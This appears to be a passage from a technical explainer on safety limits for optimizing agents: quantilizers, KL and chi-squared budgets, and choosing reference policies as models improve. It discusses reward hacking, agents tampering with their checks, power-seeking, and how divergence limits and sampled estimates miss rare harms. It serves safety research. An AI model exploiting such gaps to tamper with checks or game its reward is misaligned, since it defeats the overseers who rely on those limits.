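In Mountain Car, a car in a valley has to reach a finish line quickly, but the proxy rewards it for being far to the right. Carey recorded 901 demonstrations of himself playing the task. The optimizer, a reinforcement learning agent trained only on the proxy, stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish line. In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling, and the proxy measures how far it leans forward. Carey and a student volunteer recorded 3,835 demonstrations in about four hours. The optimizer leaned forward and fell over. Video Pinball came with 380 recorded human games, and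 its proxy was the ordinary game score. The optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces and scores indefinitely, but the true reward subtracted a penalty for doing this.

The quantilizers earned more true reward than the optimizers on all three tasks, but they compared less well with plain imitation. In Hopper, only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 did substantially better than the imitator, and in Mountain Car and Video Pinball the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The paper is inconsistent about which values of q Carey tested. The text gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5, but the caption of the results chart lists 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01. The q = 0.01 setting, the only one that clearly beat imitation, is outside the range given in the text.

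These results don't follow the theory closely. A quantilizer has a guarantee only in Video Pinball, the one task of the three where the hidden reward has an upper limit, yet quantilization didn't help there. Smaller values of q didn't even produce a clear rise in the proxy reward. Too little data may be part of the reason, since the best 1% of 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations in Hopper. The experiments support quantilizing over maximizing a bad proxy, but they give no evidence about how to change q at an upgrade, because Carey never varied the quality of the reference policy.

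### Sampling instead of training

Nobody seems to have a standard way to train a large model as a quantilizer. Someone who co-wrote a proposal for risk-averse AI called this an open problem in the comments on a post by Forethought, a research organisation.

An operator can avoid the training by drawing N complete attempts from the reference policy, scoring them, and picking one at random from the best m, so that q = m/N. The bound then holds exactly, because no neural network approximation is involved. On average, Np of the attempts are harmful. Even if all of them land among the best m, each has a 1 in m chance of selection, so the risk is at most Np/m, or p/q.

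This method needs at least 1/q attempts per task, which means 10,000 for model A, 100 for model B and 10 for model C. If every attempt costs one dollar, the minimum cost of a task falls from $10,000 with model A to $10 with model C, which has the tightest budget. The safer setting is then also cheaper to run, although an attempt by model C may well cost more than one by model A.

The attempts must also have no effect on the real world until the operator picks one. If all of them ran in the company's live systems, the total risk could reach Np, which is m times the bound. Sampling therefore suits work that can be done in a sandbox, such as writing a software change for later release, but not negotiating with a customer or running a server.

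### How budgets compound over many steps

Applying the quantile at each step takes much less computation than sampling whole attempts. At every step, the agent considers a few next moves and picks from the best fraction q. But this can make a move up to 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy, and these factors multiply across steps. With q = 0.5 and 20 steps, a course of action can become 2²⁰ times as likely, or about a million times.

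Suppose that tampering with the checks takes 20 particular steps in a row, and that the reference policy takes the required step half the time at each point. It then completes the whole sequence about once in a million tasks, like model B. If each required step scores in the top half, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 per step will tamper every time, even though each step on its own would look like a choice from the better half of ordinary moves.

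To keep a whole task of T steps within the rule, the per-step value must be at least (p/ε)^(1/T). For model B, that is 0.79 over 20 steps and 0.98 over 200. At 0.98, the agent does little more than imitate at any one step. A company that gives a new model longer tasks therefore has to tighten its per-step budget even if p stays the same.

Some harms do not compound like this. Suppose a single step is enough to cause the harm, and the reference policy has at most probability r of causing it at each step, whatever came before. Then 20 steps at q = 0.5 carry a total risk of at most 40r, only twice the reference policy's limit of 20r. A step-by-step budget is therefore reasonable against isolated blunders, such as deleting the wrong file, but very weak against harms that require a plan.

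The same problem arises between tasks. According to MIRI, Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. If an agent can prepare the harm in one task and complete it in another, the company has to treat the linked tasks as one when it sets q.

One theoretical remedy limits the agent's share of time in each situation instead of its choice at each step. It applies to environments with a finite number of states, and its solution goes by the name of a quantilal policy. Write Z(s) for the share of time that the agent spends in state s, with early steps weighted more heavily, and Z₀(s) for the reference policy's share. The quantilal policy maximizes

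average reward − η · max over s of Z(s)/Z₀(s)

where η is an upper limit on the reference policy's own expected cost from harm. Suppose the reference spends a millionth of its time with the checks disabled, and the optimized policy's largest ratio is 100. The agent then spends at most a ten-thousandth of its time that way, however many steps the work takes. If a new reference is ten times as harmful, η rises tenfold and the solution moves back towards the reference, so the budget tightens without a separate rule.

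Given a complete description of the environment, an algorithm can compute a quantilal policy in time polynomial in the number of states. But a company's software systems have far too many states to list, and nobody knows all the effects of each action. The method also assumes that harm can be assigned to individual states and added up over time. To account for harm that depends on a sequence of steps, each state must include a record of the earlier steps, which makes the number of states grow very quickly.

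A second remedy deals with cases where many courses of action exploit the same flaw. An agent might find a thousand ways to disable one faulty test, all with top scores, and picking among them at random offers no protection. The p/q bound still holds, but p now includes all thousand variants. The remedy is to choose at random among separate sources of reward. If there are n sources that each yield a reward of at least δ, and at most k of them are false and worth nothing, the average true reward is at least

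δ(1 − k/n)

With δ = 0.9 and two false sources in a hundred, that comes to 0.88. But to use this in full generality, an agent would first have to estimate the rewards of every possible policy, and the operator would need a limit on k. The guarantee also weakens when the agent must spend much of its time moving between sources.

### Work that the reference would rarely do

Critics of quantilizers object that the most valuable work is unlikely under any safe reference policy. For example, researchers who want a system to find a cure for cancer can't restrict it to what people would probably do, because people have so far failed to find one.

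The formula for the success rate shows when this objection holds. To solve a task every time, the quantilizer needs a q no larger than s, and to respect the tolerance it needs a q of at least p/ε. Both are possible only if

s/p ≥ 1/ε

For the company, the reference policy must be at least 10,000 times as likely to solve the task as to cause the harm. A very rare solution can meet this condition if the harm is much rarer. For model A, whose harm rate is 1 in 100 million, a solution found once in 10,000 attempts is common enough. The objection holds for a task that the reference solves once in a billion attempts, because the budget would allow a success rate of only 1 in 100,000.

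A more capable reference can help with this by making once-rare solutions common, but only if s rises by more than p does. The two may well rise together for work that requires the same skills as the harm, such as finding security holes.

An operator can also split a hard task into stages. If a solution takes ten stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance of going well, only one in 10 billion attempts at the whole task would produce it, but q = 0.1 at each stage is enough to find it. The combined factor is still 10 billion, so the compounding problem returns in full unless something stops a harmful plan from carrying over between stages. A reviewer who inspects the work after each stage and discards anything suspicious could do that, but the guarantee would then depend on the reviewer at least as much as on q.

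### Whether quantilizers still seek power

Even limited optimization may push an agent towards acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves a result of this kind for many sorts of agent, including quantilizers.

The paper illustrates this argument with the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him, and if he goes right, he can end up with a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is the best outcome in two of them, and a piece of fruit is best in the other four. A quantilizer that starts from equal probabilities and keeps only the top third picks the best outcome, so it stays alive in those four cases. In general, if a larger set of outcomes contains n copies of a smaller one, the assignments that make the quantilizer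 favour the larger set outnumber those that make it favour the smaller set by at least n to 1. Staying alive and gaining resources usually keep more outcomes open, so the agent will tend to do both.

The proof for quantilizers assumes a uniform base distribution, in which every outcome is equally likely, and much of the result comes from that assumption. In the Pac-Man case, even an agent with q = 1, which doesn't optimize at all, survives two times out of three, because two of the three outcomes involve surviving. A base distribution that imitates human workers is far from uniform. If the imitation seizes control of a server once in a million tasks, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000, whatever its proxy reward. The theorem is also based on a count of possible goals, but developers don't choose goals at random. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results do not prove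 that people will build power-seeking AI.

The result is more worrying when the reference is a capable agent. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods produce agents that developers can redirect to a wider range of goals, and that such agents will more often seek power. If so, the probability p of power-seeking rises with each upgrade, and the quantile multiplies it.

MIRI argued in its announcement that a quantilizer would avoid seizing resources, or handing its decisions to a maximizer, if such actions were very unusual in its base distribution. That was plausible for a distribution of human actions. But a reference policy that writes software may start other agents, request new permissions and run optimization programs as part of its normal work. The company can't rely on these actions being rare, so it has to count the harm they lead to when it measures p.

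## Tightening the KL budget as capability rises

Most developers limit their models with KL divergence instead of a quantile. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a KL penalty against a reference policy as the most popular safeguard against over-optimization in 2026. An operator who upgrades a reference model will therefore usually have a KL limit to reset.

A KL budget of 4.6 nats is a far looser limit than a quantilizer with q = 0.01, even though the quantilizer is never more than 4.6 nats from its reference. KL divergence is an average of logarithms, so a policy can make one rare action millions of times as likely with only a modest increase in divergence.

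### The worst case for a rare harm

To find out how much harm a budget allows, sort everything the agent might do into two events, harm and no harm. Sorting actions into groups can't increase the divergence. So if the reference causes the harm with probability p and the optimized policy with probability y, a budget of K nats requires

y · ln(y/p) + (1 − y) · ln((1 − y)/(1 − p)) ≤ K

The left side is zero when y = p and rises steadily to ln(1/p) when y = 1. For any budget below ln(1/p), exactly one value of y above p uses up the budget, and that value is the highest harm rate the budget allows. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) uses the same fact to find the worst environment an agent might face.

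| Reference model | Base harm rate p | Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | Any policy within 4.6 nats | Any policy within 10 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 million | 28% | 58% |
| B | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 38% | 76% |
| C | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 46% | 90% |
| D | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 | 75% | 100% |

For model A, a harm rate of 58% means that the harm has become 58 million times as likely. The logarithm of 58 million is 17.9, and multiplying it by the 58% of tasks where the policy causes the harm adds 10.4 nats to the KL divergence. Harmless actions have become less likely, which subtracts 0.4 nats.

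*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses the same formula to calculate the budget needed to reverse a model's usual answer to a yes-or-no question. For model B, 6.2 nats would be enough to make tampering as likely as not.

An optimizer reaches these rates when the proxy reward is 1 for the harm and 0 for everything else. Usually, other actions would score highly too. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best policy within 10 nats raises the average score by 4.47 standard deviations. An action that scores exactly at the new average becomes about 22,000 times as likely, and one that scores less than 2.24 standard deviations above the old average becomes less likely than before. If tampering scored at the new average, model A's harm rate would be about 1 in 4,500, far below 58% but still above the company's tolerance. The company can't count on this lower rate because it doesn't know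 how highly its proxy scores tampering.

### The budget that meets the tolerance

To keep the harm within the risk tolerance ε, the company can put y = ε into the inequality. When both probabilities are small, the largest safe budget is approximately

K = ε · (ln(ε/p) − 1) + p

With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, the KL budget is about 0.0008 nats for model A, 0.0004 for model B and 0.0001 for model C. As before, no budget works for model D.

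Budgets this small allow almost no improvement in reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that if rewards are normally distributed, a budget of K nats can raise the average reward by at most √(2K) standard deviations. That limit is 0.04 standard deviations for model A, 0.03 for model B and 0.02 for model C, while quantilizers with the same tolerance gain between 1.75 and 3.96.

The safe budget depends on the base harm rate p only through a logarithm and a tiny added term, so it shrinks only about sixfold from A to C even though p rises a thousandfold. A company that starts at 10 nats and halves the budget at each upgrade would tighten a little too slowly, but its main mistake would be starting more than 10,000 times too high. Model B's worst-case harm probability would be 41% at 5 nats, and model C's would be 27% at 2.5 nats.

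Checking that a policy stays within such a budget would also be hard. Developers estimate KL divergence from samples of the policy's output. If an agent based on model B tampered once in 10,000 tasks, the tampering would add about 0.0005 nats to the average, all of it from that one task. A sample of 1,000 tasks would probably include no tampering. Even ordinary estimates can be wrong. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a study of language models that act as judges, plots some negative recorded KL values, although true KL divergence can't be negative, and warns against reading the recorded values as raw measurements.

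A small divergence constrains the severity of rare harms even less. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) constructs two distributions of losses that are almost identical on average but differ by any chosen amount in the one-in-N case. By its formula, the one-in-a-million loss can rise from 14 units to 24 with a divergence of 0.00003 nats.

### A fixed penalty instead of a fixed budget

Developers who penalize divergence instead of capping it choose a coefficient β and train the policy to maximize

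expected proxy reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Under a fixed KL budget, the penalty per nat adjusts until the policy stays within the limit. If β is fixed instead, that penalty is constant, and the policy moves away from the reference model for as long as each additional nat increases reward by more than the penalty.

The penalty has a surprisingly useful property. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, state the well-known solution to this problem:

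π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Here r(a) is the proxy reward of action a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, exp(r/β) is at most exp(1/β) and Z is at least 1, so no action can be more than exp(1/β) times as likely as under the reference. With β at about 0.217, this limit is about 100, the same as for a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

So the company could index β to the base harm rate:

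β ≥ 1 / ln(ε/p)

This gives a β of 0.109 for model A, 0.217 for model B and 0.434 for model C. If the scores are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.15, the penalized policy gains 0.15/β standard deviations, which is 1.38 for A, 0.69 for B and 0.35 for C. These gains are smaller than a quantilizer's, but they are 20 to 35 times what a certified KL budget allows.

For model B, the penalized policy is about 0.24 nats from its reference, hundreds of times the "safe" budget of 0.0004. The guarantee still holds because it comes from the form of the policy. The 0.24 nats alone would not rule out a harm rate of 2.6%.

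The guarantee therefore holds only for an exactly optimal policy, but training produces only an approximation. Khalaf and colleagues point out that computing the exact solution is infeasible for a language model because Z depends on every possible continuation of the text.

The limit set by a given β also depends on the scale of the reward. If an agent can earn up to 1 at each of 20 steps, optimization can raise an outcome's probability over the reference model's by a factor of up to exp(20/β). β then has to be 20 times as large to give the same limit as when the total reward is at most 1. An operator who changes the scoring at an upgrade may loosen the limit without changing β.

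Developers also often adjust β during training to hold the divergence near a target, which turns the penalty back into a budget. The strength of the guarantee then depends on the β that the adjustment settles on. The adjustment does not enforce the target at every moment, either. *ARES* (2025), which uses a KL budget to control how long a model reasons, proves only that its controller meets the budget in the long run.

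If β stays fixed when the reference model is upgraded, the optimized policy's KL divergence from the new model depends on how much that model's scores vary. If they vary half as much as before, the divergence is a quarter as many nats. But the factor exp(1/β) stays the same, so the bound on harm still rises in proportion to p.

### Why a better imitation barely helps

A more capable reference may imitate trustworthy people better, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that, for an idealized imitator, this is a very weak reason to allow a larger departure.

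Their imitator acts according to a weighted mixture of every computer program that could have produced the people's behaviour. Shorter programs start with more weight, which halves for each additional bit of length. The imitator then shifts weight towards the programs that predicted the demonstrations well.

1. Choose an event that has never happened during the demonstrations. For every program that describes the people, there is a twin that behaves identically until the event happens and then switches to earning nearly the maximum reward.

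2. The twin is longer only by the code needed to recognize the event, compute the reward and search for a good plan. Call this extra length Δ bits. The twin starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original.

3. The event has not happened yet, so both programs have made the same predictions. No amount of data so far can have lowered the twin's weight relative to the original's.

4. When the event does happen, the imitator gives a probability of at least about 2^(−Δ) to the twin's plan. An agent that adopts the plan pays at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats, for the rest of its life.

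If the additional code were 100 bits long, a lifetime budget of about 69 nats would be enough for near-maximal reward. If only an unsafe strategy, such as seizing control of the reward, can earn that much, the budget offers no protection, even if the people being imitated would never have used that strategy. By contrast, if the imitator gave the plan a probability of exactly 2^(−100), a quantilizer with q = 0.01 could raise that probability to only about 1 in 10²⁸.

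The bound does not include the length of the demonstrations. More data helps only by using up simple events, so the agent must wait for one that takes more code to recognize. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity. To illustrate this slow growth, they compare the simplest new thing that happened to someone last month with the simplest in the second month of their life. Self-driving cars still meet new road conditions after enormous amounts of training data.

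A low average imitation error doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose trusted people never take some action, and the imitator takes it once in a thousand tasks. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.001 nats. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the people. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that, in planning with a learned model, the guarantee for a situation weakens as the situation becomes rarer, and a planner may choose a rare branch on which the model is wrong.

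The theorem assumes an imitator that nobody can build and an agent capable enough to find the near-optimal plan. Cohen and colleagues concede that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. They propose replacing the reference with an imitator that asks for help when it is unsure. For an operator who keeps an ordinary imitator, the result removes one argument for loosening the budget, namely that the new model has seen more data.

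### The teacher that stopped talking

To test part of the argument, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a text conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, played the student and served as the reference policy. Another model scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

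The researchers first tried a fixed penalty but could not find a value that worked. The agent ignored a low penalty as soon as it discovered a high-reward strategy, and it never learned anything under a high one. The researchers then built a policy that could not exceed a given KL budget over a whole episode, and trained agents with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

The agents learned to say nothing, because a silent teacher usually got an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Mixtral initially gave silence a low probability, so the agents used much of their KL budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral gave silence a higher probability, and staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With 20 nats, the teacher also had enough budget to switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewarded replies into the episode. With 10 nats, it stayed silent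 less consistently.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, judged pairs of transcripts. It chose the 10-nat agent over the unoptimized model in 15.3% of comparisons, and the 20-nat agent over the unoptimized model in 11.3%. It chose the 20-nat agent over the 10-nat agent in only 17.7%.

If a policy adopts a behaviour completely within a KL budget of 10 nats, the reference must show that behaviour in at least one of about every 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers answer their students with repeated silence that often. If they are right, the agent found a simple behaviour that people almost never show and whose probability Mixtral overestimated.

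When the researchers lengthened the episodes without raising the total budget, silence did not become less common, and with a budget of 20 nats it became more common. The average KL per token fell, but more of the conversation came after the switch. A per-token limit therefore seems safer than it is on long tasks, since 0.04 nats per token adds up to about 10 nats over 256 tokens and 4,000 nats over 100,000.

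The experiment involved one task and a few training runs, and the teacher's silence harmed no one. The result supports the claim that a KL-limited agent can exploit simple behaviours that its reference failed to rule out, but it doesn't show that such behaviours will be catastrophic.

### When errors in the reward have heavy tails

So far the rewards have been bounded or normally distributed. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study proxies whose errors are occasionally enormous. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error, and ask how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any decaying exponential.

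Suppose the chance that the error exceeds t is 1/t². An error above a million then has a probability of 1 in a trillion. A policy that produces such an error in 1 of every 100,000 tasks raises its average proxy reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.00015 nats, because it rarely changes its behaviour. With an exponential tail, the same gain would require around 10 nats.

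Kwa and colleagues prove that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach an arbitrarily high average proxy reward within any KL budget, however small. If true value is light-tailed, such policies can end up no better than the reference in true value even as their proxy reward grows without limit, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart. If the proxy's error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value is unbounded, weakening the KL penalty makes true value grow without limit.

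Threshold selection has a similar weakness. Under slightly stronger assumptions, the average true value of the actions above the cut-off falls back to that of the reference as the cut-off rises. A quantilizer with a very small q would then do no better on average than the reference, though its bound on harm would still hold.

To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored tens of thousands of random or model-written texts, and the reward distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards. Producing the best one 1% of the time would have used 13.35 nats of KL divergence to raise the reward by about 0.02, which is a very inefficient way for an optimizer to increase reward.

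This is reassuring about those two models, but samples of that size are too small to show much about the extreme tail, and a light-tailed reward only suggests a light-tailed error. Independence is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues admit. A company that replaced test scores with, say, the money an agent saves could face much heavier tails. Capping the reward prevents this form of the catastrophe, but the KL budget can still fail, since the worst cases of 58% to 100% arise with a reward that never exceeds 1.

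### What followed the over-optimization curves

Gao and colleagues (2023) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement and trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels. They found that true reward, as scored by the gold model, rises and then falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports a similar decline at high KL budgets for methods that train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model.

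Those curves did not show how the best budget depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues ran a newer version of the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 300,000 comparisons. Performance rose roughly with the square root of whichever was smaller, the KL budget K or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

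In their theory, the best budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, so ten times as many comparisons raise it by only about 2.3 nats. That budget is chosen for average quality and is not suited to limiting rare harm. For 300,000 comparisons the logarithm is 12.6, and a budget of 12.6 nats would let model B's harm rate reach 93% in the worst case.

Khalaf and colleagues studied how true reward changes as optimization increases, for methods that draw several answers and select among them. Under common conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point. It may rise and then fall, fall and then rise, improve throughout, or get worse from the start. Their algorithm finds the turning point, which they call the hacking threshold, and stops there. To use the algorithm after an upgrade, an operator would need to measure true quality again for the new model, and the threshold would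 reflect the rare harm only if those measurements included it.

### What a tighter limit costs

The penalty coefficients used in practice are far below those that would certify a tolerance. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to summarize posts with β at 0.001, 0.005 and 0.01. Even if the rewards had been between 0 and 1, the largest of these values would allow a factor of exp(100), or about 10⁴³.

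At a β of 0.001, the gold reward collapsed. At 0.01, it peaked at a divergence of around 100 and then declined, and the final model beat human-written summaries in 21% of comparisons, up from 15.7% before optimization. Ono and colleagues also tried giving less weight to answers whose rating as better or worse than average would flip after a slight change to the reward model. At a β of 0.01, this raised the win rate to 60%. It did not prevent the collapse at 0.001, so the KL penalty was still necessary.

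A tighter limit can also stop a model from learning. Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) found in *Extreme Region Policy Distillation* that stricter KL limits only lowered the best score their models could reach on mathematics problems. They argue that much of the divergence was wasted on changes that didn't improve the answers.

The method first trains a "teacher" on a fixed set of attempts with little restriction, then trains the original model to follow the teacher's preferences under a strict limit on how far it can move. On a model with 4 billion parameters, the first teacher raised the average score from 67.9 to 73.8 and moved 0.041 nats per token from the original. Its student scored 71.1 but moved only 0.010 nats per token. After three rounds, the student scored 76.4 at 0.037 nats, better than the first teacher and slightly closer to the original. Continuing without the second stage reached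 only 74.0 at 0.054 nats.

An operator who has to tighten a KL limit could use this to recover some performance, but the budget would still be far too large to certify the tolerance. Over a solution of 10,000 tokens, 0.010 nats per token adds up to 100 nats, and 18.4 nats are enough to make model A's harm certain. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the student drops rare harmful behaviour along with the other waste.

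Tightening the KL budget may even weaken safety training. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) varied how far a model could move from its reference while learning to be safe. Within the range tested, models that had moved further remained safer after later training on other tasks. If a company applies one KL limit to all of its training, tightening that limit could leave the next reference with a higher p.

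### Chi-squared divergence as a substitute

Replacing the KL divergence may do more than shrinking the budget. The chi-squared divergence (χ²) averages the factor by which a policy has made its own actions more likely, minus one, instead of the factor's logarithm. A huge factor on a rare action then costs far more. For a harm with base rate p, the policy's harm rate is at most

p + √(χ² · p · (1 − p))

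A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a χ² of at most 99. Among all policies within that limit, model B's worst case is about 1%. This is a hundred times the quantilizer's own bound, but much lower than the 38% allowed by a KL budget of 4.6 nats.

To certify that the company's tolerance is met, χ² can be at most about 1 for model A, 0.01 for model B and 0.0008 for model C. If scores are normally distributed, these limits allow gains of 0.94, 0.10 and 0.03 standard deviations. Switching from a KL budget to a χ² budget therefore helps considerably while the reference is very safe, but the advantage has nearly disappeared by model C.

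Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, recommend χ² for a different reason. They prove that KL regularization is too weak to stop a model from exploiting gaps in its preference data. The guarantee for KL generally requires data on every policy the model might adopt, while the guarantee for χ² only requires data covering the good policy one hopes to match. Their method changes one line of a popular training algorithm, so it is easy to substitute. But the guarantee is about average reward, so it doesn't replace a bound on a specified harm.

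Total variation distance, another common measure, would be a poor choice because it counts only how much probability has moved, regardless of how unusual the new actions were. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent limited by total variation distance raises the probability of only reward-maximizing actions, even if its reference imitates trusted people perfectly. A KL limit at least prevents the agent from taking actions that have zero probability under the reference.

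χ² weighting may help mainly by keeping the optimizer closer to its starting policy. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) tested simulated robots that search for plans with a high learned reward, starting from a policy that imitates demonstrations. Harder search reduced the true return by up to 76%. χ² and ordinary KL weighting gave similar results at the same KL distance from the starting policy, so most of the benefit of χ² came from staying closer to that policy.

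Bakshi and Bose's theory can be used to calculate how far the planner should move from its reference. The true gain can fall short of the apparent gain by at most √χ² times the spread of the scorer's errors. If the errors vary as much as the scores, no movement can guarantee an improvement, and the planner should stay with its reference. Bakshi and Bose estimated the error spread by ranking 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by true return. With this rule, the robot succeeded in every run on two tasks where harder search often failed.

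The rule kept 86% to 94% of the imitating policy's return on those two tasks, so no optimization would have been even better there. It also lost some of the benefit on a task where search helped. When one author ranked the pairs for a scorer trained on that author's labels, the robot opened a drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, because comparing a scorer with the person who labeled its training data can't reveal the mistakes they share.

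## Keeping a deliberately weaker reference policy

When models C and D arrive, the company in the example could keep model B as its reference. With q still at 0.01, the bound on tampering would stay at 1 in 10,000. The newer models could still be useful for scoring model B's attempts, because a better judge picks better attempts. Using them this way wouldn't raise the bound, since p/q holds for any proxy reward.

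Training model D with a penalty for departing from model B is riskier, because training starts from D's behavior. Before the reward has any effect, D tampers with its checks on 1 task in 1,000, which is 1,000 times B's rate. Using B as the reference guarantees nothing until training has pulled D close to B, so the company would have to check the finished policy.

### What each candidate is supposed to lack

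An older checkpoint is only one option. The case for each candidate depends on something it supposedly lacks, which the operator can test.

| Reference | What it supposedly lacks | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Older checkpoint | Skills that newer models have gained | Repeat the old measurements with today's tasks and tools |
| Smaller model | The ability to carry out long plans | Ask it to cause the harm, with the best harness available |
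| Imitation of people | Behaviour that the people would avoid | Compare its actions with theirs, especially in unfamiliar situations |
| Model trained without dangerous material | Knowledge that the harm requires | Test the knowledge directly, then again with web access and after brief retraining |
| Imitator that abstains when unsure | Willingness to act on a guess | Give it unfamiliar tasks and count how often it acts anyway |

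These assumptions have to hold for the whole agent. A model whose training data left out a dangerous technique may still find it on the web, and a small model trained on a larger model's answers may have learned to behave like the larger one.

An older checkpoint also has a track record. If the company's agent has completed 30,000 varied tasks without tampering, then by the rule of three its tampering rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This bound comes from observing the optimized agent directly, so it doesn't require an estimate of p. However, it assumes that someone would have noticed any tampering, and it no longer holds if the tasks or the proxy reward change.

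### When a weaker reference helps

A weaker reference may cause less harm, but it also solves fewer tasks, so the optimizer has to select harder. If the proxy ranks every acceptable solution at the top, a quantilizer needs a q of about the useful rate s to find one reliably. The bound p/q then becomes

harm rate ≤ p/s

Weakening the reference therefore helps only if p falls by a larger factor than s. Three invented references show both outcomes.

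| Reference | Useful rate s | Base harm rate p | Bound p/s | Attempts needed (about 1/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 |
| Middling | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| Weak | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 1 million |

Moving from the strong reference to the middling one cuts s by a factor of 1,000 and p by a factor of 10,000, so the bound improves tenfold. Moving from the middling reference to the weak one cuts s by a factor of 100 but p by only a factor of 10, which cancels the improvement. The weak reference is therefore no safer than the strong one, but it needs 100,000 times as many attempts.

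With 1/s attempts, the chance that at least one is acceptable is only about 63%. A 95% chance takes about 3/s attempts, and the bound for an operator who picks the best of them is 3p/s. Only the middling reference would then meet the company's tolerance of 1 in 10,000. But it would need around 30,000 attempts per task, compared with about 30 for the strong one, so each attempt would have to cost a thousandth as much for the total to be the same.

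Real proxies also make mistakes, which matter more as s falls. Suppose 1 attempt in 100,000 is unacceptable but passes the company's tests. With the strong reference, almost every attempt that passes is good. With the middling one, 1 in 11 passing attempts is bad, and with the weak one, 10 in 11 are. A weak reference therefore needs a more accurate proxy, which is a good reason to use the newest model as the judge.

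The test can give different answers for different harms, since a weaker model may make more mistakes but be less able to cause harms that require skill. A rate of 1 in a billion is also too low to confirm by counting occurrences, so the company would need evidence that the reference is incapable of the harm.

### A model that writes as a good person

Adam Jermyn doubts that selecting from a human-like reference gains much. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, he considers a language model trained on human text and given a prompt that describes the writer as a good person who wants to accomplish the task. The prompt can fail, since the model may write as someone who wrongly believes they are good. If the prompt works, a single sample is about as safe as a random good person's plan and no more powerful, so it is very unlikely to take over the world or solve quantum chemistry.

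Taking the best of many samples finds rarer plans. One might read like a brilliant biologist's best work, and another might come from a simulated deceptive AI posing as that biologist. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than the underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful.

He expects p and s to be similarly low, with the reference producing breakthroughs about as rarely as disasters. This is plausible for open-ended research, but he measures neither rate. For a routine software repair, s could be many thousands of times p, and selection would then be worthwhile.

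He also objects that even 10,000 samples provide only about 13 bits of selection, and he suspects that a bigger model would be a more efficient way to get the same ability. One commenter replied that quantilizers only have to be safer than other optimizers, not safer than the model they sample from. The commenter was more worried that the training distribution might never have been safe.

### Why an imitation is not as safe as the person

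If two towns are each within five miles of a third, they are at most ten miles apart. Mathematicians call this the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues prove that KL divergence doesn't obey it, so an agent can stay close to a good imitator and still be infinitely far from the people the imitator copies.

This gap is likely because of how developers train imitators. Training minimizes the divergence of people's behavior from the imitator's, which heavily penalizes giving too little probability to what people do but barely penalizes giving too much to what they don't do. Suppose people disable a safety check once in a billion tasks, and the imitator does so once in 100,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 could then disable the check as often as once in 10,000 tasks if it sampled from the imitator, compared with at most once in 100 million if it sampled from the people.

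So an operator who uses an imitation must measure the imitation's own harm rate. The people's harm rate would be enough only with a limit on how much more likely the imitation makes any action than the people do. If the imitation makes no action more than c times as likely, the quantilizer can multiply that ratio by up to 1/q, so it makes no action more than c/q times as likely as the people do. Here c is at least 10,000, and ordinary training puts no upper limit on it.

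### An imitator that asks for help

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that, with high probability, keeps c at 1. It takes each action with a probability no higher than the lowest that any plausible model of the demonstrator assigns to it.

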